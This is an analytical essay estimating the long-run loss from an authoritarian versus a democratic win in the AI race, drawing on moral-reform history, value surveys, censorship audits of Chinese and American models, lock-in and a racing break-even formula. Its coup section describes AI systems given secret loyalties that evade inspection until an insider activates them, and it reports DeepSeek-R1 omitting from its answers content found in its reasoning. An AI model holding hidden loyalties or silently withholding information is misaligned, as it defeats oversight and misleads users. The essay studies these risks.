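Taiwan's voters also did not lead every reform. Same-sex marriage became law because the constitutional court required it in 2017, even though about 70% of voters in a 2018 referendum chose to define marriage as between a man and a woman. The comparison is therefore evidence for the value of courts, free campaigning and limits on power at least as much as for majority rule.

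### Would past progress continue?

Even if democracies have been better at moral reform, Forethought doubts that past moral progress is a good guide to the future, because the forces behind it may have been temporary or accidental.

Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries happened to win. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union the Cold War, they might be much more authoritarian. If so, the claim that open societies discover moral truths would be weaker. But it would also mean that victors shape what later generations believe, so L could be very large by the standards of someone who holds liberal values today.

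Outside pressure is another explanation for authoritarian reforms. Britain pushed many other countries to end slavery, and its navy was raiding Brazilian ports when Brazil stopped importing slaves in 1850. Forethought also mentions the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890 after years of pressure from the American government. A state with a decisive lead in AI would face no comparable pressure, so reforms made to satisfy stronger powers are weak evidence that an authoritarian winner would reform. Democracies have needed outside pressure too. In 1952 the American government told the Supreme Court that school segregation was damaging the country in its competition with the Soviet Union.

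The most serious doubt concerns labour. Industrial economies may have favoured liberal and egalitarian values because societies that held them did better economically. Rulers needed healthy, educated workers, and workers could strike. If AI does nearly all the work, people lose this source of power under either regime. Elections might still protect citizens of a democracy, which would keep L high, but rulers would no longer also depend on those citizens' work. The growth studies face the same problem, because Acemoglu and colleagues found signs that democracy raises income partly through better schooling and health care, which would add little to output in an economy that didn't need human workers.

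The need for labour has also given powerful people a reason to enslave others. If digital minds do the work and human labour loses its value, that reason would apply to digital minds rather than humans. The history of elected American governments protecting profitable slavery may then be more relevant than the history of wages or strikes.

Finally, some changes may look like progress only because we hold the values that won. Forethought gives the example of total utilitarianism, which judges a society by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. If American women had kept having at least four children on average, the country would now have over a billion people. A total utilitarian could count the move to smaller families as an enormous loss, although almost nobody describes it that way. The growth of prisons and factory farms also complicates the claim of steady improvement. This objection is strongest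 for moral realists. Someone who estimates L by their own considered values can accept that those values came from history and still prefer a winner who shares them.

### From decades to the far future

The effects on income and deaths can't be converted directly into L. A 20% gain in income is worth about nine years of growth at 2% a year. If an authoritarian winner used distant galaxies exactly as a democratic winner would, but started nine years later, almost none of the future's value would be lost. An autocracy could also grow faster than any democracy and still fill those galaxies with things of no value. Even 169 million murders, terrible as they are, would be a tiny fraction of the lives in a civilisation that spread through space, so they matter for L mainly as evidence of what unchecked rulers might do with much greater power.

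The evidence about moral reform is more relevant, but there is much less of it. Countries copied and coerced one another, so dozens of abolitions are not dozens of independent tests. Democracies in which nearly all adults can vote are also little more than a century old, and no regime, democratic or authoritarian, has ever been secure against every rival.

Suppose someone gives equal weight to two views. On the first, regime type has little effect on whether a society corrects its moral mistakes, and L is 10%. On the second, it has a large effect, and L is 85%. If V_D is the same on both, L is about 48% overall. If they think the history of moral reform is twice as likely on the second view, L rises to 60%. If they think most of those reforms happened because rulers needed workers, L should stay close to 48%.

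## Values found in opinion surveys and in Chinese and American AI models

No past government could decide what to do with distant galaxies, so history is only indirect evidence of what people would do with that power. Researchers can ask people directly in surveys. They can also already test how Chinese and American AI models respond to political questions, which is relevant because a state that won the race might build its values into its AI.

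### A survey on eternal punishment

Wei Dai's case for slightly preferring a Chinese-led future relied partly on his claim that belief in eternal punishment is more common in the West. But in the comments on OscarD's essay, a co-author of a survey on the subject replied that about 16% to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme, eternal punishment, compared with about 10% to 14% of Americans.

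The full results are in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay co-written by Clare Harris, who analysed the survey. The team asked 3,082 adults in six countries to rate their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. The statements were that people should create hell if it doesn't exist, that the world should have a system for inflicting unbearable pain forever on those who deserve it, and that the respondent would create such a system if they could.

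Respondents counted as consistent endorsers only if they agreed, chose "Forever" from 11 options when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and separately said that at least 1% of humanity deserves such pain forever.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
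| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

These figures cover only 1,084 of the participants. The others failed one of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, gave an impossible age, or contradicted themselves about what people deserve. For example, the team excluded anyone who said that 80% of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and 60% deserves unbearable pain forever.

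One commenter suspected that many people had answered at random, because a table showed a quarter of Chinese respondents condemning at least 58% of humanity to eternal pain. The researchers replied that the table covered an unfiltered sample of 2,980 people. After filtering, a quarter of Chinese respondents condemned at least 10% of humanity. According to a follow-up comment, such a large change suggests that the Chinese participants were less careful than the British and American ones, so the filtered data may still be noisier for China.

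The authors replied that people answering at random would rarely qualify as consistent endorsers, and that the headline rates held up without any of the filters. A random respondent has a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing with a given statement and a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever", so at most about 4% would qualify. Random answers would pull China's rate down. But careless people don't always answer at random. Someone who agrees with everything and picks the last option would easily qualify, because "Forever" came last. The authors also concede in the essay that people in a hurry may have treated the questions as a chance to condemn evil people.

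Recruitment is a more serious problem for the comparison. The American and British samples came from the online platform Prolific, and the others came from another platform, Positly. The platforms attract different people even within one country. Among Americans, 39% of those on Prolific called themselves atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% on Positly. The gap between China and the United States could therefore be partly due to the difference in platforms. The survey also can't separate regime type from culture, because its only two well-established democracies are both rich and English-speaking.

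Suppose the gap is real, and 17% of Chinese people and 12% of Americans favour eternal torture. If a democratic winner divided the galaxies equally among its citizens and let them do as they liked, the people who favour torture would own 12% of the galaxies. That could make V_D negative on theories that give great weight to suffering. The other 88% could vote to forbid the torture, but nobody could overrule a dictator who favoured it. So L probably depends more on whether such people can be stopped than on the five-point difference in how common they are.

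A dictator is also unlikely to be a typical citizen. In the survey, wanting to create hell correlated with sadism (0.25) and with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37). These correlations are modest, but if people who seize power tend to have such traits, a dictator is more likely than the average citizen to want to create hell.

### Strangers, animals and future people

In the 2017–2022 round of the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, more than 60% of Chinese respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with fewer than 40% of Americans. But Americans report more trust in people they are meeting for the first time, so many Chinese respondents may take "most people" to mean people they know. Trusting strangers is also different from caring about them, since a person could expect strangers to be honest and still do nothing to help them.

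*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes people from "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies as less inclined to favour their own group or seek revenge, and more inclined to apply moral principles to everyone. If he is right, that is a reason to prefer a winner such as the United States, but democracy is only one of the five features. The essay adds that WEIRD people are also typically overconfident, and that some of the worst atrocities took place in WEIRD societies.

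Democracies differ in their attitudes to the death penalty, so one can't represent them all. *Death Penalty Views in China, Japan and the U.S.* (Lambert, Wang and colleagues, 2010) compared college students using data from 2005. Support was highest among Chinese students, followed by Japanese and then American students. Chinese and Japanese students were also more likely than Americans to believe that executions deter crime. Someone who supports a punishment because they think it prevents crime doesn't necessarily think that suffering is good in itself, and would lose that reason to inflict it if AI prevented crime by other means. The same could be true of some people who said in the other survey that they wanted to create hell.

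Few sources compare how much people in different countries care about animals and future generations. OscarD thinks Western countries are more likely to extend moral concern to animals, but calls American factory farming awful and is unsure how much difference this greater concern would make. A commenter on *The long-term future*, a survey of attitudes, notes that many respondents preferred smaller populations. If that preference is common everywhere, it would make both publics less interested in filling the universe with happy people. On a linear theory of value, V_D and V_A would then both be lower, and L might not change.

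Charitable giving might be better evidence of people's values than their survey answers. OscarD cites a ranking of 24 countries in which China came last, giving 0.03% of GDP, while the United States gave 1.44%. He gives this little weight because the two countries' cultures and economies differ so much. American figures include large donations to churches, and the US tax system rewards donors. Chinese people may support relatives instead, which doesn't count as charity. China's government also restricts independent charities, so low giving could result from authoritarian rule rather than from people caring less. Giving varies widely among democracies too. In the same ranking, Germany, France and Japan each gave less than 0.2% of GDP, and Russia gave more than any of them.

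These attitudes affect L only if the public can influence what happens. The seven members of China's Politburo Standing Committee could ignore Chinese public opinion entirely. According to a comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an American victory would by default leave a company's chief executive or board in charge, in which case American opinion might not matter much either.

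### What China requires of its AI models

Tests of AI models provide evidence about governments and companies rather than the public. Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required output to uphold "core socialist values". They also ban content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity or social stability.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains how the government enforces these rules. Companies whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. The regulator then audits their models, with particular attention to political questions, and can fine companies or shut them down. It ran an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025 and reported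 that the AI company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* by CEIAS, a European institute that studies Asia.

China's AI rules are better evidence of what the government fears than of the future it wants. The official list of core socialist values includes democracy, freedom and equality, which a liberal could endorse, so we can't predict from the list alone what an AI built to uphold it would do. The bans are more specific, but they mainly protect the state from opposition.

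### What Chinese models leave out

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models released between 2023 and 2025, repeating each up to 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused less than 3% of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

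The gap in refusals and errors between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. This suggests that politics explains much of the gap, though technical weakness or a shortage of training data could also contribute. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, was the only one released before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that its academic origins could also explain its low rate, and that their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the censorship.

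Newer tests show that simple comparisons of refusal rates can mislead. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared four Chinese and four American models on harmful requests, half of them political. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other requests of similar severity. But randomly relabelling the eight models as Chinese or American would produce a result at least that large about a quarter of the time. Leaving out two permissive American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, eliminated the extra 18 points.

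Liu and colleagues' second experiment is more convincing because it compares each model with itself. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the names of the cities and the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. They were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the aim was to support the government.

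This pattern matters for moral progress because the campaigns against slavery described earlier depended on meetings, petitions and recruitment, the kinds of activity these models are least likely to help with. If citizens came to rely on AI for most of their work, a government that controlled the models could make organising much harder without banning it.

Censorship can also happen without a refusal. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics that the Chinese authorities had censored elsewhere. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare the two. Only 12 topics produced an error or an empty reply. In another 72 cases, about 11%, words from the question appeared in the reasoning but none appeared in the answer. Many of these cases involved criticism of the government or calls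 for collective action.

Qiu and colleagues found no such omissions on 20 neutral topics, but that sample is too small to show much. If the true rate there were also 11%, they would still have had roughly a one in ten chance of finding none. Counting words is also a crude measure, because an answer can discuss a subject in different terms. But a broader comparison supports their conclusion, since answers on sensitive topics kept significantly fewer of the key words from the reasoning than answers on neutral topics did.

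They also gave DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated V3's answers as what R1 would have written without interference. R1's actual answers were less likely than V3's to include words such as "transparency" and "oversight", and more likely to include words common in the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, such as "innovation". The second result is weak evidence of propaganda, since "innovation" is also common in business writing.

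A model's behaviour can depend on the language of the question. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that one Chinese model, GLM-Z1, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions when asked in English, including those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. In Chinese, it refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong, even though its developers had not removed the information.

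Newer systems may be replacing refusals with answers that omit information. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) examines this change in models that interpret images. Users can recognise a refusal and look elsewhere, but they may not notice when an answer leaves something out.

### Slant in American models

American models have political leanings too. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Training data is a likely reason. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that text from state-controlled media ends up in training data and makes models more favourable to the leaders and institutions it praises. An authoritarian state can therefore influence a democratic winner's AI without controlling the company that builds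 it.

The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) describes research in which leading American models often refused to criticise authoritarian leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticised leaders of democracies. It is an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, so it deserves less weight than the audits. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on political claims, including 50 factually grounded criticisms of China. Its results point the opposite way for at least one model, Claude Opus 5, which complied with 83% of requests involving those criticisms and 70% of requests involving harmless political claims. Ten of the 19 models treated the criticisms of China much like other political topics. Censorship partly explained the low scores of two Chinese developers.

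Liu and colleagues cite work by Maarten Buyl and others showing that models from different parts of the world also take different ideological positions. In 2024 David Rozado gave political questionnaires to 24 language models, most of them American, and most of their answers were left of centre. Those positions came from the training text, the people who rated the answers and the companies' decisions, so an American model can fail to represent American voters even without government interference.

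Still, Chinese law requires companies to suppress certain political views, whereas American companies can release competing models with different slants. If one company's answers are biased, users can compare them with another's. A democracy that won the race but had a single official AI would lose much of that advantage.

### What a secure regime might build

Today's Chinese models reflect the rules of a government that can still lose power. They tend not to help people organise, even in support of the government, which suggests that the rules are meant to prevent independent political movements. A ruler who had no fear of losing power might relax these rules, or might keep them for doctrinal reasons.

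Companies' fear of punishment makes it harder to infer the rulers' own wishes from Chinese models. These models refuse some criticism that involves no organising, although censors have often tolerated such criticism on social media. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may block too much because allowing a forbidden answer could harm them more than refusing an acceptable question. A government that built its own AI might set different limits.

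A ruler might also keep an uncensored model for himself while his subjects use a censored one. DeepSeek's reasoning and GLM-Z1's English answers show that developers can restrict what a model tells the public without removing the information from the model. Censorship of public models therefore doesn't prove that the ruler's own advice would be poor. He could learn about an objection to his plans while preventing everyone else from hearing it.

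## Whether a democratic winner would stay democratic and keep its values open

Most comparisons so far have assumed that a democratic winner stays democratic and an authoritarian one stays authoritarian. Few political systems of either kind have lasted more than a couple of centuries. Advanced AI might make them last far longer, but it might first help someone overthrow a democracy. A democracy that survived could also make its present values permanent, including any that are mistaken.

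### How AI could make a regime permanent

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that advanced AI could make lock-in possible by removing each of the main causes of political change. Until now, rulers have died without being able to choose their successors' values, and rebels, foreign enemies and new inventions have upset their plans. People usually doubt lock-in because nothing in politics has been permanent so far, but that record comes from a world where all these causes were present.

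The essay takes its central mechanism from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (AGI is artificial general intelligence). They define a feature of society as becoming locked in at a certain time if its long-run state was unpredictable before then and much more predictable afterwards. Society can keep changing after lock-in, as long as the range of possible long-run outcomes has become much narrower.

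A government without serious rivals could try to make its constitution last forever by training an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal. It would build every police and military robot to obey that AI, and store copies of the AI in many places so that no single accident could destroy them all. The systems enforcing the constitution day to day would keep learning and might drift from their purpose, so the government would regularly reload an original copy to check them. It could also ask that copy what the constitution was meant to say, whereas judges today have to guess what the people who wrote an old constitution meant.

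Rulers might also live indefinitely, through medicine or as digital copies. Forethought imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Most new minds will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, so a dictator could create subjects who sincerely support him and need no surveillance. Foreign enemies would not threaten a state that dominated the world. Even if no state did, whoever first claimed a star system could keep it if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer.

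A government doesn't need all these tools at the start. If it can hold power for 10 years, it can use that time to find ways of holding it for another 20, then another 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The essay estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the future's value by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. So even an advocate of the idea expects most of today's uncertainty to remain. In *Weak point in most important century*, a writer who had argued that this century could shape billions of years lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote the fuller treatment.

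That treatment makes a good case that lock-in is feasible, but not that people in power would choose it. Forethought points to the many past attempts at lock-in as evidence that they would. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Well-meaning governments have a motive too, because leaving the future open means accepting some risk that fascists will one day control it.

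### How a democracy could fall

Workers' loss of bargaining power could threaten elections as well as moral progress. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that even democracies could well become autocratic once neither the economy nor the army needs human labour. Citizens would still have votes, but votes matter only if governments leave office when they lose. Today a general strike can force out a government that refuses to leave, but a government whose machines did all the work could ignore a strike.

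Until now, coups have needed soldiers. In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, but lawmakers got in and voted the decree down within hours. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly, which robots loyal to the president would not have done.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, analyses how this could happen. According to Forethought's account of their work, there are three main dangers:

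- A leader could have AI systems built to obey him personally, instead of the institution he heads.
- Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that nobody else can detect.
- A small group could have sole access to AI with exceptional ability in strategy, cyberwarfare or weapons design.

Secret loyalties are especially hard to guard against because the plotters could install them years before a coup. A military AI could pass every inspection and obey its elected commanders until an insider gave it different orders.

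Elected officials could also lose power without a coup. Whoever builds superintelligence has to decide whom it obeys, and Forethought thinks the most obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AI soon did more than 99% of the economy's work, that board, perhaps a dozen people, might control the world even though a democratic country had won the race. The board could hand power back to elected politicians, but only if it wanted to.

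Governments can defend against these risks by requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, giving courts and legislatures a share in overseeing it, and stopping even senior executives from altering it unobserved. Forethought also wants to prevent any single country, even a democratic one, from dominating the world, and prefers a coalition of democracies or a multilateral project. Winning could itself endanger a country's democracy, because a lead large enough to decide the future would also free the winner's leaders from foreign pressure and give anyone planning a coup far more to gain.

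### How democracies are doing now

Many democracies are already weakening, before superintelligence exists. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) track this in *Democracy Report 2026* with an index that combines the quality of elections, civil liberties, and the power of courts and legislatures to restrain the executive. In 2005, 12 countries were becoming less democratic and 27 were becoming more democratic. By 2025, 44 were becoming less democratic and 18 more democratic. Over the same period, the share of the world's people living in democracies fell from half to about a quarter, partly because India now counts as an autocracy on this index.

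The democracy score of the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest one-year fall in the country's history. Its rank dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179 countries, and its score returned to its 1965 level. Most of the decline came from weaker limits on the president. The score for Congress's power to restrain the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest in more than a century. President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. A decline of this size took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán and about a decade in India under Narendra Modi.

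The scores rest on the judgement of country experts, who may disagree about how much a given abuse matters. Nord and colleagues also reassess elections only in years when they take place, so the 2025 figure relies on the 2024 American vote, which they consider free and fair. The midterm elections of November 2026 will show whether voters can still punish the governing party. Courts have held up better than Congress, though their score fell from 0.90 to 0.84.

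One country's decline doesn't show what every democracy would do. Denmark, Sweden and Norway have the highest democracy scores in the world, though none of them is likely to win a race to superintelligence. Some declines also reverse. Voters in Brazil in 2022 and Poland in 2023 removed governments that had been weakening democracy, before it broke down completely. But Poland has not regained its 2015 score, and Zambia, which became a democracy again in 2022, was back to being an autocracy by 2025.

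Those recoveries depended on incumbents giving up power after losing an election. An incumbent with loyal AI forces could refuse. Present trends are therefore probably a better guide to how often leaders will try to escape democratic limits than to how often they will succeed.

It is harder to estimate how often an authoritarian winner would open up. Nord and colleagues report that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed, but that figure is based on ten countries and doesn't measure how often autocracies begin. None of the seven successes, which include Fiji, the Seychelles and Bolivia, is a major power. Of the 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, only three were listed as democratising.

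### How regime change alters the loss

Even a very small risk of collapse makes eventual collapse almost certain if the risk never goes away. If a democracy has a 99% chance of surviving each period, its chance of surviving n periods is 0.99^n, which falls below 1% after 459 periods. If each period is a decade, that is about 4,600 years, a tiny fraction of the time stars will keep shining. On this calculation, a democratic victory is hardly worth having, because democracy would almost certainly end with most of the future still to come.

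However, there is little reason to expect the risk to stay constant. If it were 1% in the first period and halved in each later one, a democracy would have a 98% chance of lasting forever. We also don't know the true risk. Someone who thinks a permanent 1% risk and no risk at all are equally likely should give democracy at least a 50% chance of surviving, however many periods pass.

The calculation also ignores the chance that an autocracy later becomes democratic. Suppose that in each period a democracy has a 1% chance of collapsing into autocracy and an autocracy has a 4% chance of becoming democratic. In the long run, the world would be democratic 80% of the time, whoever won the race. The effect of who won shrinks by 5% each period, so less than 1% of it remains after 100 periods. If regimes kept changing like this, L would be close to zero for a long future.

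If lock-in eventually stops the changes, the useful question is what kind of rule is in place at that moment. Let s be the probability that lasting open rule follows a democratic victory, and r the probability that it emerges after an authoritarian one. Open rule here means a democracy that can still change its values. If O is the value of a future under lasting open rule and C the value under lasting closed rule, then

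V_D = s × O + (1 − s) × C

V_A = r × O + (1 − r) × C

G = V_D − V_A = (s − r) × (O − C)

If O is 0.10, C is 0.02 and regimes never change (s = 1 and r = 0), the loss L is 80%. The table shows how L falls when regimes can change.

| Chance of lasting open rule after a democratic win (s) | L if r = 0 | L if r = 0.1 | L if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 56% |
| 0.7 | 74% | 63% | 42% |
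| 0.4 | 62% | 46% | 15% |

With r at 0.1, lowering s from 0.7 to 0.4 halves the gap, G, from 4.8 points to 2.4. L falls less steeply, from 63% to 46%, because V_D also falls. Someone pessimistic about American democracy can therefore still believe that an authoritarian victory would destroy nearly half of the expected value, if they are even more pessimistic about authoritarian states opening up. If s and r are equal, L is zero.

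The formula treats all closed rule as equally bad, but closed rule after a democratic collapse may be worse or better than closed rule after an authoritarian victory. A person who seized a democracy in a coup might be worse than a ruling party whose leaders have to answer to each other. If s is 0.4, r is 0.1, and C is 0.01 after a democratic collapse and 0.02 after an authoritarian victory, L falls from 46% to 39%. But a decayed democracy might keep some independent courts and private property, and let its citizens settle space as they liked. If C is 0.04 after a democratic collapse and still 0.02 after an authoritarian victory, L rises to 56%.

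### A majority that freezes its own values

A democracy could keep holding fair elections and still stop improving morally. Forethought mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances mainly because older generations die and newer ones hold better views. If moral progress works the same way, it requires new people whose values their predecessors did not choose. Once parents and companies can design minds, they may make sure that each generation agrees with the last. They could do this without meaning any harm, since most people already hope their children will share their deepest values.

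Forethought suggests that voters could also face strong social pressure to alter themselves so that they permanently hate views their community considers racist or communist. Many would agree because they were sure they were right. Alternatively, the world might begin by making only a few minimal moral rules permanent and then gradually add more.

Democratic majorities have tried to make moral mistakes permanent. In early 1861, two-thirds majorities in both houses of the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment from letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Its supporters hoped to avert a civil war, but the war came anyway, and too few states ratified the amendment for it to take effect. Even if enough had, a later generation could have ignored it, unless an AI had been enforcing the constitution as its drafters understood it.

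Factory farming is a likely example of a mistake that democracies are making now. Their voters are willing to restrict it but have been reluctant to end it. In 2018, 63% of Californian voters approved a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very tight confinement. In 2022, 63% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming, even though it allowed up to 25 years for the change. Advanced technology may make meat without animals so cheap that factory farming dies out, in which case freezing values before that technology arrived would be far worse than freezing them after. But the technology would not change the attitude that made factory farming acceptable, which is that people may use other minds for profit if those minds can't object.

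That attitude would matter enormously for digital minds, which could eventually far outnumber humans. Elections give them little protection. If digital minds can't vote, the electorate may be a tiny minority of the minds it governs. But if they can, whoever makes the most copies could win every election, so even voters who cared about digital minds would have a reason to refuse them the vote. Forethought includes the rights of AI systems among the questions nobody is yet wise enough to settle.

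A majority could also forbid what a minority values most. The benefit of having many powerholders came largely from people with unusual values buying distant galaxies that nobody else wanted. Suppose most voters think it wrong to create digital minds, or feel that space should stay untouched. They would give up almost nothing by banning these projects everywhere, because few of them had plans for those galaxies, but the ban could prevent most of the value that the minority would have produced. The minority could offer to pay for an exemption, but people who think something is deeply wrong often refuse payment to allow it.

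Some permanent bans would be valuable. In the survey on eternal punishment, more than one in ten Americans consistently supported it, and a democracy would lose nothing by banning torture forever. A democracy that locked in its values could therefore be much better than a dictatorship or no better at all, depending on what it locked in.

This possibility affects L through s. Suppose democracy has a 70% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 57% chance of staying open to moral change. Then s is about 0.4. If a frozen democracy is worth no more than a dictatorship, and r is still 0.1, L is 46% instead of 63%. If a frozen democracy is worth 0.05, because its citizens can still trade and its laws prevent the worst cruelty, L is 54%.

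### Elections as a means of correction

The main reply to this worry is that elections let people change their minds. In February 1959 about two thirds of Swiss voters, all of them men, rejected letting women vote in national elections, but in a second referendum in February 1971 about two thirds approved it. The men who held power had agreed to share it without a revolution or a lost war.

Twelve years is too short for generational change to explain most of this. Even if a quarter of the voters had been replaced by 1971, with every departing man an opponent and every newcomer a supporter, support would have risen from 33% to only 58%. It actually reached 66%. Many men must therefore have changed their minds, unless very different groups turned out for the two votes. This suggests, encouragingly, that voters who lived forever could still be persuaded.

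Other features of the Swiss case are less reassuring. Women campaigned for the vote, and in 1969 thousands of them marched on the capital. Minds designed to accept their position would not protest. Almost every neighbouring country already let women vote, and the Swiss government's plan to join the European Convention on Human Rights while still excluding women caused a scandal. A state that dominated the world would have no neighbours to put pressure on it. In the half-canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, men refused women the vote in local matters as late as April 1990 and gave way only after Switzerland's highest court overruled them that November, but there would be no higher court to overrule a global majority.

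Elections correct mistakes only if a later vote can undo an earlier one. Forethought therefore proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set time unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued in a letter to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years. Madison replied that regular expiry would leave the country without a settled government and make property rights uncertain.

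Jefferson took the figure of 19 years from mortality tables, which showed that about half the adults alive on a given day would have died by then. If people stopped dying, the same voters would keep renewing the same laws, and his argument would be much weaker. Calendar time may also be the wrong measure if AI systems think thousands of times faster than humans. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

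Temporary commitments have sometimes worked. The US Constitution protected the import of slaves from a federal ban only until 1808, and Congress banned it from the first day it could, although slavery continued for decades. Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Its members started to negotiate permanent terms after five years, and these came into force four years later. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

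But the United States needed those countries, since a global network is of little use without partners abroad. A state with a decisive lead in AI would have less reason to offer terms that expire. Expiry dates can also become a formality. Britain's income tax is legally temporary, but Parliament has kept renewing it since bringing it back in 1842. And some decisions can't be undone by letting a law expire. No later vote can recall settlers who have left for another galaxy at nearly the speed of light, which is why Forethought wants to delay large-scale space settlement as well as limit how long laws about it last.

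The technology that makes lock-in possible could also help prevent it. An AI that can enforce a constitution forever could also enforce an expiry date on it, or protect elections and the right to criticise the government while leaving every other law open to change. Germany's constitution already attempts something like this by forbidding any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. A democracy that used AI to enforce similar limits could become more likely to stay democratic without locking in most of its values. It would still have to decide in advance who counts as a citizen, and a permanent mistake could exclude most of the minds that will ever exist from citizenship.

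## How the estimate changes the case for racing

A democratic state that speeds up its AI development makes an authoritarian victory less likely but a takeover by misaligned AI more likely. How much added takeover risk is worth accepting depends on L, the long-run value that would be lost if an authoritarian state won instead of a democratic one.

### The break-even loss

Suppose the democratic state can either race, developing AI as fast as possible with less time for safety work, or be cautious, which gives its authoritarian rival a better chance of winning. Let p_R be the probability of a takeover if the democratic state races and p_N the probability if it doesn't. Let q_R and q_N be the corresponding probabilities that the authoritarian state wins, given no takeover.

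Set V_D at 1 and count a takeover as 0, so that an authoritarian victory is worth 1 − L. If there is no takeover, racing has an expected value of (1 − q_R) + q_R × (1 − L), which simplifies to 1 − q_R L. Caution has an expected value of 1 − q_N L. Racing is therefore better if

(1 − p_R)(1 − q_R L) > (1 − p_N)(1 − q_N L)

Solving for L gives the break-even loss, at which the two options are equally good:

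break-even loss = (p_R − p_N) / [(1 − p_N) q_N − (1 − p_R) q_R]

Racing adds takeover risk, but it also reduces the overall probability that an authoritarian state decides the future. Racing is worthwhile if L is larger than the added risk divided by the reduction in probability.

The inputs in the table are illustrative, since nobody knows the real values. In the table, caution has a 20% takeover risk and a 35% chance of an authoritarian victory, and racing cuts the chance of an authoritarian victory to 10%.

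| Takeover risk if the state races | Extra risk from racing | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 2 points | 10% |
| 25% | 5 points | 24% |
| 30% | 10 points | 48% |
| 40% | 20 points | 91% |
| 45% | 25 points | 111% |

An L of 10% justifies accepting about 2 extra percentage points of takeover risk, an L of 50% about 10, and an L of 90% about 20. In the last row of the table, racing is a mistake unless an authoritarian victory would be worse than extinction.

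A person's theory of value can matter as much to this decision as their view of the two governments. A single forecast gave an L of 90% on a linear theory and 8% on a strongly saturating one, which would justify about 20 extra points of risk on the first theory and fewer than 2 on the second. The published estimates and models disagree just as widely. The forum simulation's L of 16% would justify about 3 points, while the 99.9% from comparing a committee of seven with a million powerholders would justify 22.

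Uncertainty about L does not by itself favour caution. The expected value of each option falls linearly as L rises, so someone who thinks L is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, with the same V_D in both cases, should act as if L were 50%.

### What a takeover is worth

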